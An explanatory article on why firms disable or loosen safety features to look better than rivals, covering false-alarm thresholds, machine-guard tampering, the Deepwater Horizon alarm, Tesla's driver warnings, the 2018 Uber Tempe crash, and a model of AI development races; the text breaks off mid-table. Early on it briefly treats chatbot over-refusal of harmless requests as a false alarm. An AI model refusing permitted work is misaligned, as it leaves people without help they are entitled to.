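# Switching off safety features to keep up with competitors

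## How a safety feature can make a product look worse

Developers of cars, aircraft and artificial-intelligence models sometimes disable, delay or loosen a safety feature because it makes their product look worse than a rival's. Safety features are meant to prevent or reduce harm by interrupting, as when a car brakes automatically, an alarm sounds or a chatbot declines to answer. Some of these interruptions turn out to be needless, and a competing product that interrupts less often can seem better, even if the only difference is that it protects people less. A central case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software delayed emergency braking for one second after detecting a hazard.

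The practice is hard to judge because a safety feature can look defective when it is working as designed. Automatic emergency braking, for example, brakes hard when a collision seems imminent. If it waited until a collision was certain, it would often brake too late, so it is designed to act on incomplete evidence. As a result, it sometimes brakes for something harmless, such as a plastic bag. The driver feels a violent stop on an empty road and concludes that the car is faulty.

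That stop is a false alarm, because the feature acts when there is no hazard. The opposite error is a miss, when the feature fails to act on a real hazard. The trigger threshold is how probable a hazard must seem before the feature acts. With the same sensors and software, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, so only better detection can reduce both. Chatbots make the same two errors. For example, refusing a harmless request (over-refusal) is a false alarm.

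A developer who wants fewer interruptions without paying for better detection can remove the feature, disable it, make it optional for the user, or leave it out of the next design. The developer can also raise the threshold for braking, or delay braking so that brief false detections pass first, though the delay also loses time in a real emergency. Some of these changes are much easier to notice from outside than others. An inspector can see that a sensor is missing, but a threshold is a number in a file, and two cars with very different thresholds can have the same brakes and the same description in the brochure.

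The product can look bad to customers, investors, the press, a chief executive on a demonstration ride, or readers of a public ranking that scores products on smoothness or helpfulness. Most of them see the product only briefly, and in that time they are far more likely to see a false alarm than a real emergency.

### Where the threshold should sit

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Write C_FA for the cost of a false alarm, C_miss for the cost of a miss, and p for the probability that the hazard is real. If the feature acts, it acts needlessly with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FA. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper course when the first quantity is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

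p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

The rule assumes that a timely response prevents all of the harm and that a correct response has no downside. If braking only sometimes prevents the collision, the threshold should be somewhat higher.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a needless hard stop does 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does 1,000, counting harm to everyone. The rule then sets the threshold at 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the car should brake even when there is very probably nothing to hit. A well-set feature that guards against a grave harm will therefore be wrong most of the times it acts near its threshold.

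The maker counts only the losses that reach it. A false alarm counts as 5, because an irritated customer complains, warns friends or buys another brand. A miss counts as only 20 of the full 1,000, because most of the harm falls on the injured and their families. The maker's threshold is therefore 5/25, or 20%, which is 200 times higher than when everyone's losses are counted. Most of the increase comes from the harm that the maker does not bear. Leaving out that harm would by itself raise the threshold to about 5%, while the greater weight on false alarms would by itself raise it to only about 0.5%.

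If the probability of a hazard is 10%, the expected loss for everyone combined is 0.9 from braking and 100 from not braking. For the maker, the figures are 4.5 and 2, so its car doesn't brake. This can happen even if nobody at the company is reckless or misreads the sensors.

Any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A designer who picks 20% is treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. The numbers are certainly contestable, and comparing a death with an annoyance may seem objectionable, but a designer can't set a threshold without making that comparison.

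### Why the false alarms are what people see

The feature looks even worse when hazards are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car meets 10 real emergencies per million miles, and that its emergency brake catches 95% of them but also raises one false alarm per 1,000 miles. Over a million miles, the brake makes 9.5 correct stops and 1,000 needless ones, so about 99% of its hard stops are needless. If false alarms fell a hundredfold, to one per 100,000 miles, about half of its hard stops would still be needless.

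Combining these rates with the costs above shows when each party would want the brake switched on.

| Per million miles (invented numbers) | One false alarm per 1,000 miles | One false alarm per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| False stops | 1,000 | 10 |
| Correct stops | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Share of hard stops that are false | 99% | 51% |
| Cost of false stops to everyone | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harm prevented, for everyone | 9,500 | 9,500 |
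| Cost of false stops to the maker | 5,000 | 50 |
| Harm prevented, for the maker | 190 | 190 |

If everybody's costs are counted, the brake is well worth having in both columns, even the one where 99 in 100 stops are false. The maker gains from it only in the second column. Better detection can therefore bring the maker's interest back into line with everyone else's, but improving detection takes time and money, while the maker can switch the brake off immediately for free.

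Drivers also experience needless stops far more often than real emergencies. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year in the first car gets about ten needless hard stops a year and meets a real emergency about once in ten years. Roughly nine in ten such drivers will finish their first year with complaints but no emergency. On a 20-mile demonstration ride, the chance of a needless stop is about 2%, compared with 0.02% for a real emergency.

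Even when the brake prevents a collision, the driver may not know it, because a false alarm feels the same: the car stops abruptly and there is no crash. A driver who never saw a cyclist in the car's path will count the stop as another fault. Telling a prevented collision from a false alarm requires reconstructing the event from the car's records, or comparing accident rates across many cars with and without the feature. The maker may be able to do that, but a customer or reviewer usually cannot.

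The benefits of switching the feature off are also easier to see than the harms. Needless stops end that day for every driver, while the additional collisions happen later and to only a few people. Each collision will also have other causes that an investigator can point to, such as a distracted driver or a dark road.

### Guards, alarms and warnings that people found a nuisance

People were switching off safety features they found a nuisance long before self-driving software existed. The broadest evidence concerns machine guards, the covers, gates and interlocks that keep workers' hands away from moving parts or stop the machine when someone opens a guard. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) drew on 940 short questionnaires about German metalworking companies, completed by occupational safety experts, mainly inspectors and safety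 engineers, who were attending insurers' training centres. Relying on professional judgement rather than a count of guards, the experts estimated that workers or their firms had tampered with 14% of protective devices permanently and another 23% temporarily.

The researchers also had inspectors document 202 cases of tampering, and the reasons were mostly practical. Operators could not see the work properly with the guard in place, or the guard took up the room they needed. Bypassing it let them work faster, and in many cases no one penalised them. Some operating modes could not be used without a bypass. On the questionnaire, respondents named troubleshooting 423 times and setting up 372 times as modes in which tampering was necessary, compared with 143 times for automatic running. Operators also rated the added danger much lower than the inspectors did, as one would expect if most bypasses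 end without an injury.

The HVBG, the federation of statutory accident insurers behind the project, put the 37% figure more strongly. Its announcement, hosted by DGUV, the German social accident insurance body, gives it as a share of all stationary industrial machines, whereas Lüken and colleagues give shares of protective devices. The HVBG added that most of the machines were recent models with the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares conformity with European rules, so old equipment was not the main problem. It also said that some suppliers explained how to defeat the guard and even provided the tools. *Machine safety* (2012), from KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, attributes much of the tampering to machines that can't be set up or checked for faults safely.

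Later evidence supports this. Between the end of 2019 and the summer of 2022, the German insurers' safety institute surveyed 840 company safety specialists. According to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), the institute estimated that more than a quarter of machines had manipulated guards and that this caused about 10,000 injuries a year. It also found that management mostly tolerated the practice. In Britain, the national safety regulator, HSE, published research in which managers and operators of computer-controlled machine tools described defeating the interlocks as the norm, though the sample was small and may not represent the industry. The reasons in the German study concern the worker, the machine and the supervisor, and would apply even in a firm with no competitors, although faster work can matter to a firm under price pressure.

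The general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon is a single case with much higher stakes and a more disputed record. The drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 crew members. Three months later Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a federal panel that its general alarm had been "inhibited". He testified that the rig's managers "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning" by false alarms (Claims Journal, 2010). The sensors still monitored for fire, explosive gas and toxic gas, but he said the sound and light alarms were off (WBUR's *Worker*, 2010). Williams said he had asked about the setting in 2009. PBS reported his testimony that the alarm had been in this state for a year. According to an account reproduced by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, supervisors told him they had orders to keep it that way.

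This is an insider's sworn account, and others contested it. Transocean, which owned the rig, produced statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms. *Critical Alarms*, an article in the maritime trade publication gCaptain, argued that "inhibited" on this type of control system meant only that the automatic responses were off. By its account, the alarm would still have sounded for the two people on watch on the bridge, who could decide whether to wake everyone. The article rejects the explanation that the alarm was inhibited to let the crew sleep, though it adds that avoiding a "cry wolf" problem would have been reason enough to inhibit it.

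The effect that night is also uncertain. Williams believed that a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion, while Fox News reported that the alarm did not trigger and workers had to use the loudspeakers. If Williams is right about the motive, the false alarms bothered only the people on board. No customer was comparing the siren with another rig's, so the case is evidence that people switch off alarms because they are a nuisance, but it does not by itself show that they do so because of competition.

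Tesla's driver-attention warnings are closer to the commercial setting, because Tesla itself loosened them and advertised the change. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The car monitors the driver and warns them when their attention seems to lapse. Owners and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, call these warnings "nags".

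Tesla has been easing its driver monitoring for several years. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Tesla to Allow Disabling of FSD Steering Wheel Safety Feature* describes a plan, from around the start of 2023, to let experienced users turn off the steering-wheel reminder. Musk said that year that Tesla would reduce the reminder gradually, "proportionate to improved safety", according to *Tesla scales back driver monitoring with latest Full Self-Driving release* in Teslarati, an outlet friendly to the company. Tesla moved to monitoring drivers with a cabin camera in 2024 and has since let US drivers keep their hands off the wheel at any speed, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, which relays a report from the trade site Electrek. Version 14.3.3 came out in May 2026, and Musk confirmed that it would nag drivers significantly less.

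US regulators noticed that Tesla's marketing didn't match its manuals. In an email to the company, Tanya Topka (2025), head of the defects office at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), pointed out that the owner's manuals require hands on the wheel and constant attention, while Tesla's statements in August 2025 promised less need for attention and fewer nags. The following July, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) whether a list of the company's public claims was accurate. One of them was Musk's reply to an owner who wondered whether he could text while using FSD: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

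That letter is part of an investigation of nine crashes in glare, fog or dust, and it deals mainly with a different warning, which appears when poor visibility has degraded the system. In 2024 Tesla changed this alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why, and what studies Tesla had done of the effect on drivers. It also asked for the cutoff points of the software that detects poor visibility, every change made to reduce false detections and needless braking, and any resulting change in the rate of misses. These are the quantities in the threshold rule. The requests show that NHTSA suspects Tesla may have accepted more misses in exchange for a smoother drive, but they don't establish that it did.

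By late 2026 pressure was growing in the United States while Tesla tightened the same warnings in Europe. A congressman had asked NHTSA whether the driver monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). In October a Tesla struck a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

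The European version had started with stricter terms. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that first approved it, describes a system that checks drivers' eyes and whether their hands are available, and temporarily locks out those who are persistently inattentive. In November 2026, RDW approved further restrictions: earlier warnings, a full strike against a driver who is inattentive during a manoeuvre, and a requirement to keep hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. In *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 interpreted each round of changes as a response to concerns from EU member states and road-safety groups. A vote on EU-wide approval was possible on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's (ETSC) *Q&A* (2026).

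Tesla thus eased its warnings where annoyed customers were the more immediate concern and tightened them where it needed a regulator's consent. This fits the threshold rule, because the same company chose differently when it faced different consequences. Musk openly acknowledges the easing and attributes it to improved safety. None of this shows that Tesla was responding to a competitor, since a company with no rivals might also want to annoy its customers less.

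### When switching a feature off is justified

Switching off a safety feature is justified if the feature causes more harm than it prevents, or if something better replaces it. Both conditions must be judged by the harm to everyone, including people who never bought the product, because the 20% threshold above would pass a test based only on the maker's costs.

On the invented numbers, an emergency brake with one false alarm per 1,000 miles easily does more good than harm, since it prevents 9,500 units of harm and causes 1,000. That would reverse if it braked needlessly more often than about once every 105 miles, or if needless braking were dangerous enough. Suppose one false stop in fifty led to a rear-end collision that caused 500 units of harm. Each false alarm would then cause 11 units on average, and the total of 11,000 would exceed the harm prevented. False alarms can also create danger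 when people hear so many that they ignore a real one or disconnect the whole system. This is the serious form of the "cry wolf" argument, and it needs evidence about how people actually respond, because almost any nuisance can be redescribed as a risk of complacency.

A replacement has to cover the same hazards and be working before the old feature is removed. A machine with a safe slow-speed mode for setting up no longer needs its guard closed during that job. On the Deepwater Horizon, a bridge watch might have been an adequate substitute for an automatic siren if the people on watch could be relied on to rouse the crew as fast, and gCaptain's defence depends on that assumption.

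Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion, which it began releasing in September 2026, is a partial candidate. The feature can activate FSD when the driver appears inattentive or when braking alone may not prevent a frontal collision. According to Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026), it runs only on cars with the newer computer and an active FSD purchase or subscription. The frontal-collision function works only on highways that aren't slippery, below 85 mph, and when the car detects no pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla also released the feature months after the May easing.

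Tesla's other defence, according to Teslarati, is that FSD already has a better crash record than human drivers in many scenarios, and that fewer warnings keep people from switching it off in frustration. If drivers who turn FSD off are less safe, gentler warnings could save lives on balance. But the crash record comes from cars whose drivers were told to watch the road and were given warnings to keep them watching. It cannot show how the cars would fare with drivers who have stopped watching, which one would need to know to judge how far the warnings can safely be reduced.

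## The Uber test car that was not allowed to brake hard

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driving under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. The car belonged to the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), the self-driving car division of the ride-hailing company Uber. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down at her phone.

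The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. It also found that Uber had made its road tests more dangerous by restricting emergency braking and turning off the braking system that Volvo had built into the car.

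### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away and still in the turn lanes to the left. The car could stop from 44 mph in a little over two seconds, but ATG's software used most of the available time trying to classify her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
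| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around |
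| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | Operator takes the wheel |

Two design choices explain the confusion. ATG had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded its record of where the object had been, which it could have used to work out that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Instead, it treated her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the road like a vehicle.

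ATG's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company trained them for it. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact and then held back the brakes for one second. The car lost nearly 3 mph during that second only because it was already slowing for a right turn at the next junction. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

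### What Uber had switched off or held back

Volvo sells the XC90 with City Safety, a system that warns the driver of a likely collision and then brakes automatically, including for pedestrians and cyclists. ATG's cars turned it off whenever the computer was driving. Volvo and ATG gave the NTSB two reasons. City Safety and ATG's system used the same radar frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also could not choose between the two systems if both called for braking at once.

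These are engineering reasons, unrelated to false alarms or comfort, and the NTSB accepted that ATG was responding to technical complexities. But by the time ATG returned to public roads in December 2018, it had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would take priority, and Volvo's braking stayed on. Interference therefore explains why ATG could not simply leave City Safety running in March, but not why it tested at up to 45 mph among pedestrians before solving the problem, with software that in some respects protected them less well than City Safety.

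One of those respects was action suppression, the one-second delay. ATG's software defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 70% of gravitational acceleration, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. When it detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the factual study behind the main report, ATG introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause "unnecessary extreme maneuvers".

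ATG gave the operator no signal that the delay had begun. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes an alert at that moment, but the NTSB's final report states there was none. The alert came a second later, so the operator had to notice the danger herself.

The limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³ also capped how hard the car could brake, and how quickly braking could build up, once the delay was over. At 5 m/s³, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Tempe police found that the car could brake harder than that on the same stretch of road, at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². The NTSB gives no separate reason for the two limits. It presents them as features of a system still in development, in which the operator was the main safeguard in an emergency.

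ATG's software also would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. After the delay, the car braked up to the ceilings if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. These rules left very few emergencies in which the car would brake hard. An emergency by definition needed more braking than the ceilings allowed, and waiting a second makes an emergency worse. The car could brake hard only if the situation had eased during the delay, for instance because the pedestrian had stepped back.

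The NTSB thought a brief delay might be technically reasonable in a system that was bound to make mistakes. It objected to combining the delay with not braking when the car could no longer avoid a crash.

That left the operator, and in September and October 2017 ATG had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Until then, one employee had watched the road while another sat in the passenger seat and logged the software's errors on a laptop. ATG told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the logging simple enough for a lone operator, and that using one operator per car allowed it to run more test vehicles. Inverse also reported that Uber made the change to increase its test miles.

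The remaining operator now sometimes had to look away from the road to do the logging, and no colleague was there to notice if she looked away for other reasons. On the night of the crash she was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking in time to prevent the crash.

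### How much harder braking would have helped

If ATG had removed only the one-second delay, the collision would still have been unavoidable within the ceilings, so the software would have sounded its alert and begun its gradual slowdown one second earlier. The earlier alert might have helped an operator who was looking down, but the car still wouldn't have braked hard unless ATG had also let it do so to soften a crash it couldn't avoid.

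If it had done both, the result would have depended on how quickly the brakes could build up. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, with 1.2 seconds left. Braking at the full 7 m/s² from the first instant gives a speed at impact of

19.3 − 7 × 1.2 = 10.9 m/s, or about 24 mph.

If the braking builds up from zero at the permitted 5 m/s³, the result is

19.3 − ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 15.7 m/s, or about 35 mph.

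The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed. At 24 mph the car would have had about 40% of the energy it had at 39 mph, and at 35 mph about 80%. So the limit on how quickly braking could build up, which mainly affects how smooth a stop feels, would have cancelled most of the benefit of ending the delay.

Both figures are rough. The lower one leaves out the time brakes take to reach full force. It also assumes the car would still have reached Herzberg after 1.2 seconds, though braking would have delayed it. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency. Braking at a constant 7 m/s² over that distance, it would have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, at about 18 mph, and Herzberg would have kept walking. The higher figure leaves out the slowing for the turn, which might have reduced it to about 33 mph. Neither figure accounts for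 steering.

Braking at full power might have made an even larger difference. At the 0.92 g the police measured, a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 43.2 mph, nearly all the distance that remained. This figure again assumes instant braking, so it doesn't show that the car could have stopped in time.

City Safety would have acted slightly earlier. Volvo simulated the crash in 20 versions, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle because her exact movements were uncertain. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. With no reaction from the driver, the simulated car slowed enough for Herzberg to walk clear in 17 versions. It hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

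Volvo had an interest in this result, which assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a steady pace. Uber's test car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the range in which the system was meant to protect pedestrians. But independent evidence supports the result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

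Better detection would have mattered more than any of the braking settings. ATG reran the crash with its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history and accounted for people crossing mid-block. According to the company, that version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than four seconds before it, and prevented the crash. ATG also told the NTSB that it had since removed action suppression without any increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph and had made many other changes, so this doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary in Tempe.

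### Miles per intervention

Developers usually judged progress by the number of miles between disengagements, the moments when a human took control or the system handed it over. Uber was far behind its rivals on this measure. Morris (2017) reported leaked figures showing that Uber's operators took over once every 0.8 miles in early March 2017, slightly more often than in January. *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* (Anand, BuzzFeed News) broke down the same week by route.

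A year later, the New York Times obtained internal documents showing that Uber was still missing its target of 13 miles per intervention, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. Some outlets misreported the target as Uber's actual average. The Lowdown Blog (2018), reposting an Ars Technica article, also gave a figure for Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors (GM).

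| Developer | Place and period | Miles per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Scottsdale Road, Arizona, one week of March 2017 | 0.67 |
| Uber | Arizona State University loop, same week | 1.3 |
| Uber | Arizona, by March 2018 | Below its target of 13 |
| Cruise | California, reported in March 2018 | 1,250 |
| Waymo (Google's sister company) | California, December 2015 to November 2016 | About 5,100 |
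| Waymo | California, 2017 | About 5,600 |

Waymo and Uber counted different things, so the gap in the table, which makes Waymo's cars look more than 400 times as reliable as Uber's, is far too large to believe. Waymo reported 124 disengagements over 636,000 miles to the California regulator and said it had left out "many thousands" of routine ones a year. If the full total had been 5,000 (an invented figure), Waymo would have driven about 125 miles between disengagements. Uber's leaked figures could include routine events, such as an operator taking the wheel at the end of a trip. The roads differed too, and Arizona did not require any company to disclose its figures.

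In Uber's own data, the distance between interventions depended heavily on which ones were counted. On the university loop, its cars averaged 1.3 miles between interventions of any kind. In the same week, they covered 449 miles there without a "critical" intervention, meaning one where the system handed back control or the driver took over to prevent a likely collision. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who advised the US transport department on automation, told Anand that Uber's drivers seemed to be intervening regularly out of caution. Such caution makes a test safer but lowers the average number of miles between interventions.

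A developer can also improve the score by making its cars less safe. The NTSB cited a criticism of California's reporting rule by the researchers Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk, who argued that a company could report fewer disengagements by raising the threshold at which its system disengages, even though its cars would then drive closer to the limit of what is safe. A company that required more safeguards before letting the system keep control would report more disengagements. Uber eventually acknowledged the problem. According to a November 2018 Business Insider article, the company said in its safety report that some of its earlier measures of progress created "perverse incentives", because employees judged on miles without human help may hesitate to take control when they should.

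It is less clear that this measure encouraged Uber to suppress emergency braking. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* reported that Uber also tracked the miles between "bad experiences", such as harsh braking. Suppressing needless stops directly improves that score. But suppressing emergency braking could either raise or lower the number of interventions, since the operator now had to take over in a real emergency.

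The press ranked Uber using a misleading comparison with Waymo, though a fairer comparison would probably still have put Uber behind. Morris (2018) reported in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that Uber's cars had failed more often and more dramatically than competitors' for over a year, while the company reduced some safety precautions.

### Why Uber restrained the car

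Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in the summer of 2017 and considered closing the self-driving unit, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Boing Boing (2018). The Arizona team saw his planned visit as a critical chance to show progress and wanted to give him a ride without human intervention. 12 News, a local broadcaster, reported that he was due in April 2018.

Business Insider reported on the months before the crash, using internal documents and interviews with seven people who had worked in the unit at the time. In November 2017 a member of ATG's product team circulated a document asking engineers to think about "rider-experience metrics". It set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride at a large demonstration planned for the end of the year, separate from the chief executive's ride.

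According to Anand, Uber counted braking too hard, jerking forcefully or otherwise startling passengers as a bad experience. In March 2017 its cars had averaged 2 miles between bad experiences on one Arizona route and 7 on the other. At those rates, a ride as long as the 11-mile test loop in Tempe would have included about 1.6 to 5.6 of them. The cars may well have improved by November, but a developer still called the new limit "an awfully high bar".

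Two days after the document went out, several ATG engineers said in an email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply in an emergency. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but none of the hard braking. The engineers wrote in the email that it was better to "suppress plans with emergency actions", which suggests that this was action suppression or an early form of it. Neither Business Insider nor the NTSB makes that connection explicitly.

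The engineers gave safety as their reason, arguing that a sudden manoeuvre is dangerous if the operator does not take over in time and other drivers are not paying attention. The NTSB's count of earlier crashes gives this some support. ATG's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many followed a needless stop. According to *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018), Robbie Miller, who worked at Uber, had warned top management in a leaked email that accidents were frequent.

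As a justification, though, the engineers' argument covers only half of the threshold rule. They counted the harm of braking for nothing but relied on the operator's alertness to prevent the harm of failing to brake for a person, only weeks after ATG had removed the second operator. ATG had other ways to handle software that could not tell real emergencies from false ones, such as driving more slowly or staying off public roads.

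The motive is unclear from the email, because a needless hard stop is a false alarm, risks a rear-end collision and makes the ride unpleasant. Preventing such stops addresses all three problems, so an engineer could sincerely cite safety while a manager welcomed the smoother ride. One employee told Business Insider that the gentler responses might also have made the ride more comfortable.

The timing suggests a connection with the product document, but two days is a short time to decide on such a change, and both could have been reactions to the same immature software. The document appalled some engineers who had been working on safety problems. Other insiders blamed poor communication, saying that one team would not know that another had disabled a feature.

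ATG stopped carrying ordinary passengers in November 2017, the month of the document and the email, so anyone it hoped to impress with a smooth ride after that was more likely to be Khosrowshahi or a guest at a demonstration. Insiders said the unit's leaders feared Khosrowshahi would cancel the project and end their very well-paid jobs. Several also said some employees earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had recently ended them.

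Business Insider's two articles differ in how firmly they attribute the decision to the wish to please the boss. The main article reports that the decision "may have been motivated, at least in part", by that wish. The shorter companion piece, *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, states that the wish was part of the motive, according to employees and documents. The documents described in the main article establish the comfort target, the email and the order in which they came, but do not show that one caused the other.

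The conclusion that Uber held back the brakes so as not to look worse than its competitors also assumes that the unit needed to impress Khosrowshahi because it was behind. This is plausible. Uber had long seen self-driving cars as a competitive threat, and Khosrowshahi's predecessor, Travis Kalanick, had called them "existential", since a rival without drivers to pay could offer cheaper rides. Insiders described pressure to catch up. But Business Insider names Waymo and GM as the companies Uber was chasing only when writing about Uber's return to the road after the crash. Neither its articles nor the NTSB's reports describe anyone at Uber comparing the car's braking with a rival's. It is therefore only an inference that rivalry was a reason for the decision, although it is well established that Uber was competing with other companies when it made it.

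The evidence of competitive pressure is stronger for the switch to a single operator. Uber told the NTSB that this change let it run more test vehicles. More vehicles meant more test miles, which the industry was then using to measure progress. But Uber did not say that it was trying to catch up with anyone.

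## How a rival's choices change a developer's

A rival can affect a developer's decision even if nobody at the company mentions the rival, because the rival's product determines how many customers the developer loses by keeping a safety feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms sell equally good cars and evenly split a market worth 100. Both cars have an emergency brake that sometimes stops the car when nothing is in the way. If only one firm disables the brake, it takes 60 of the 100 because its car is smoother, but the extra accidents cost it 5 on average. If both disable it, the cars are equally smooth, so the firms split the market evenly again, and each still pays the 5.

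| What a firm earns (invented numbers) | Rival keeps the brake | Rival disables the brake |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the brake | 50 | 40 |
| Firm disables the brake | 55 | 45 |

In either column, a firm earns 5 more by disabling the brake, so each firm disables it whatever it expects the other to do. Each ends up with 45, but would have had 50 if both had kept the brake. This is a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its safety to keep up and neither gets ahead.

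When both firms disable the brake, each loses by its own measure, and both would be better off under a rule that made them keep it. A maker that ignores the harm to other people, by contrast, gains from its choice. A firm with no competitors would keep the brake, since disabling it would cause accidents without winning any customers.

That result depends on the market staying the same size. If smoother cars attracted new buyers and the market grew to 112 when both firms disabled the brake, each would earn 56 − 5 = 51. The firms would then have no shared interest in restoring the brake, and only the people at risk would have a reason to want it back.

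Accident costs matter just as much. Disabling the brake adds 10 in sales in either column, so it pays only while the firm's own accident costs stay below 10. Above that, each firm does better to keep the brake, even if its rival has disabled it and the two have no binding agreement.

### A race with one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher contest, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system and coming second earns nothing. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. After that, only the winner's precautions matter, because its system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

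A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own level of safety. They might get there gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts.

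The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If n teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives

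s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. A small μ also reduces safety, because the teams then differ little in skill and skipping precautions can decide the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. If each knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the larger risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but the size of its lead limits its safety. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e (again up to 1), since any more would make it worthwhile for the second team to undercut it.

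The table applies their formulas with μ set to 1, which makes dropping all precautions worth as much as the largest possible difference in skill.

| Risk of disaster when μ = 1 | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
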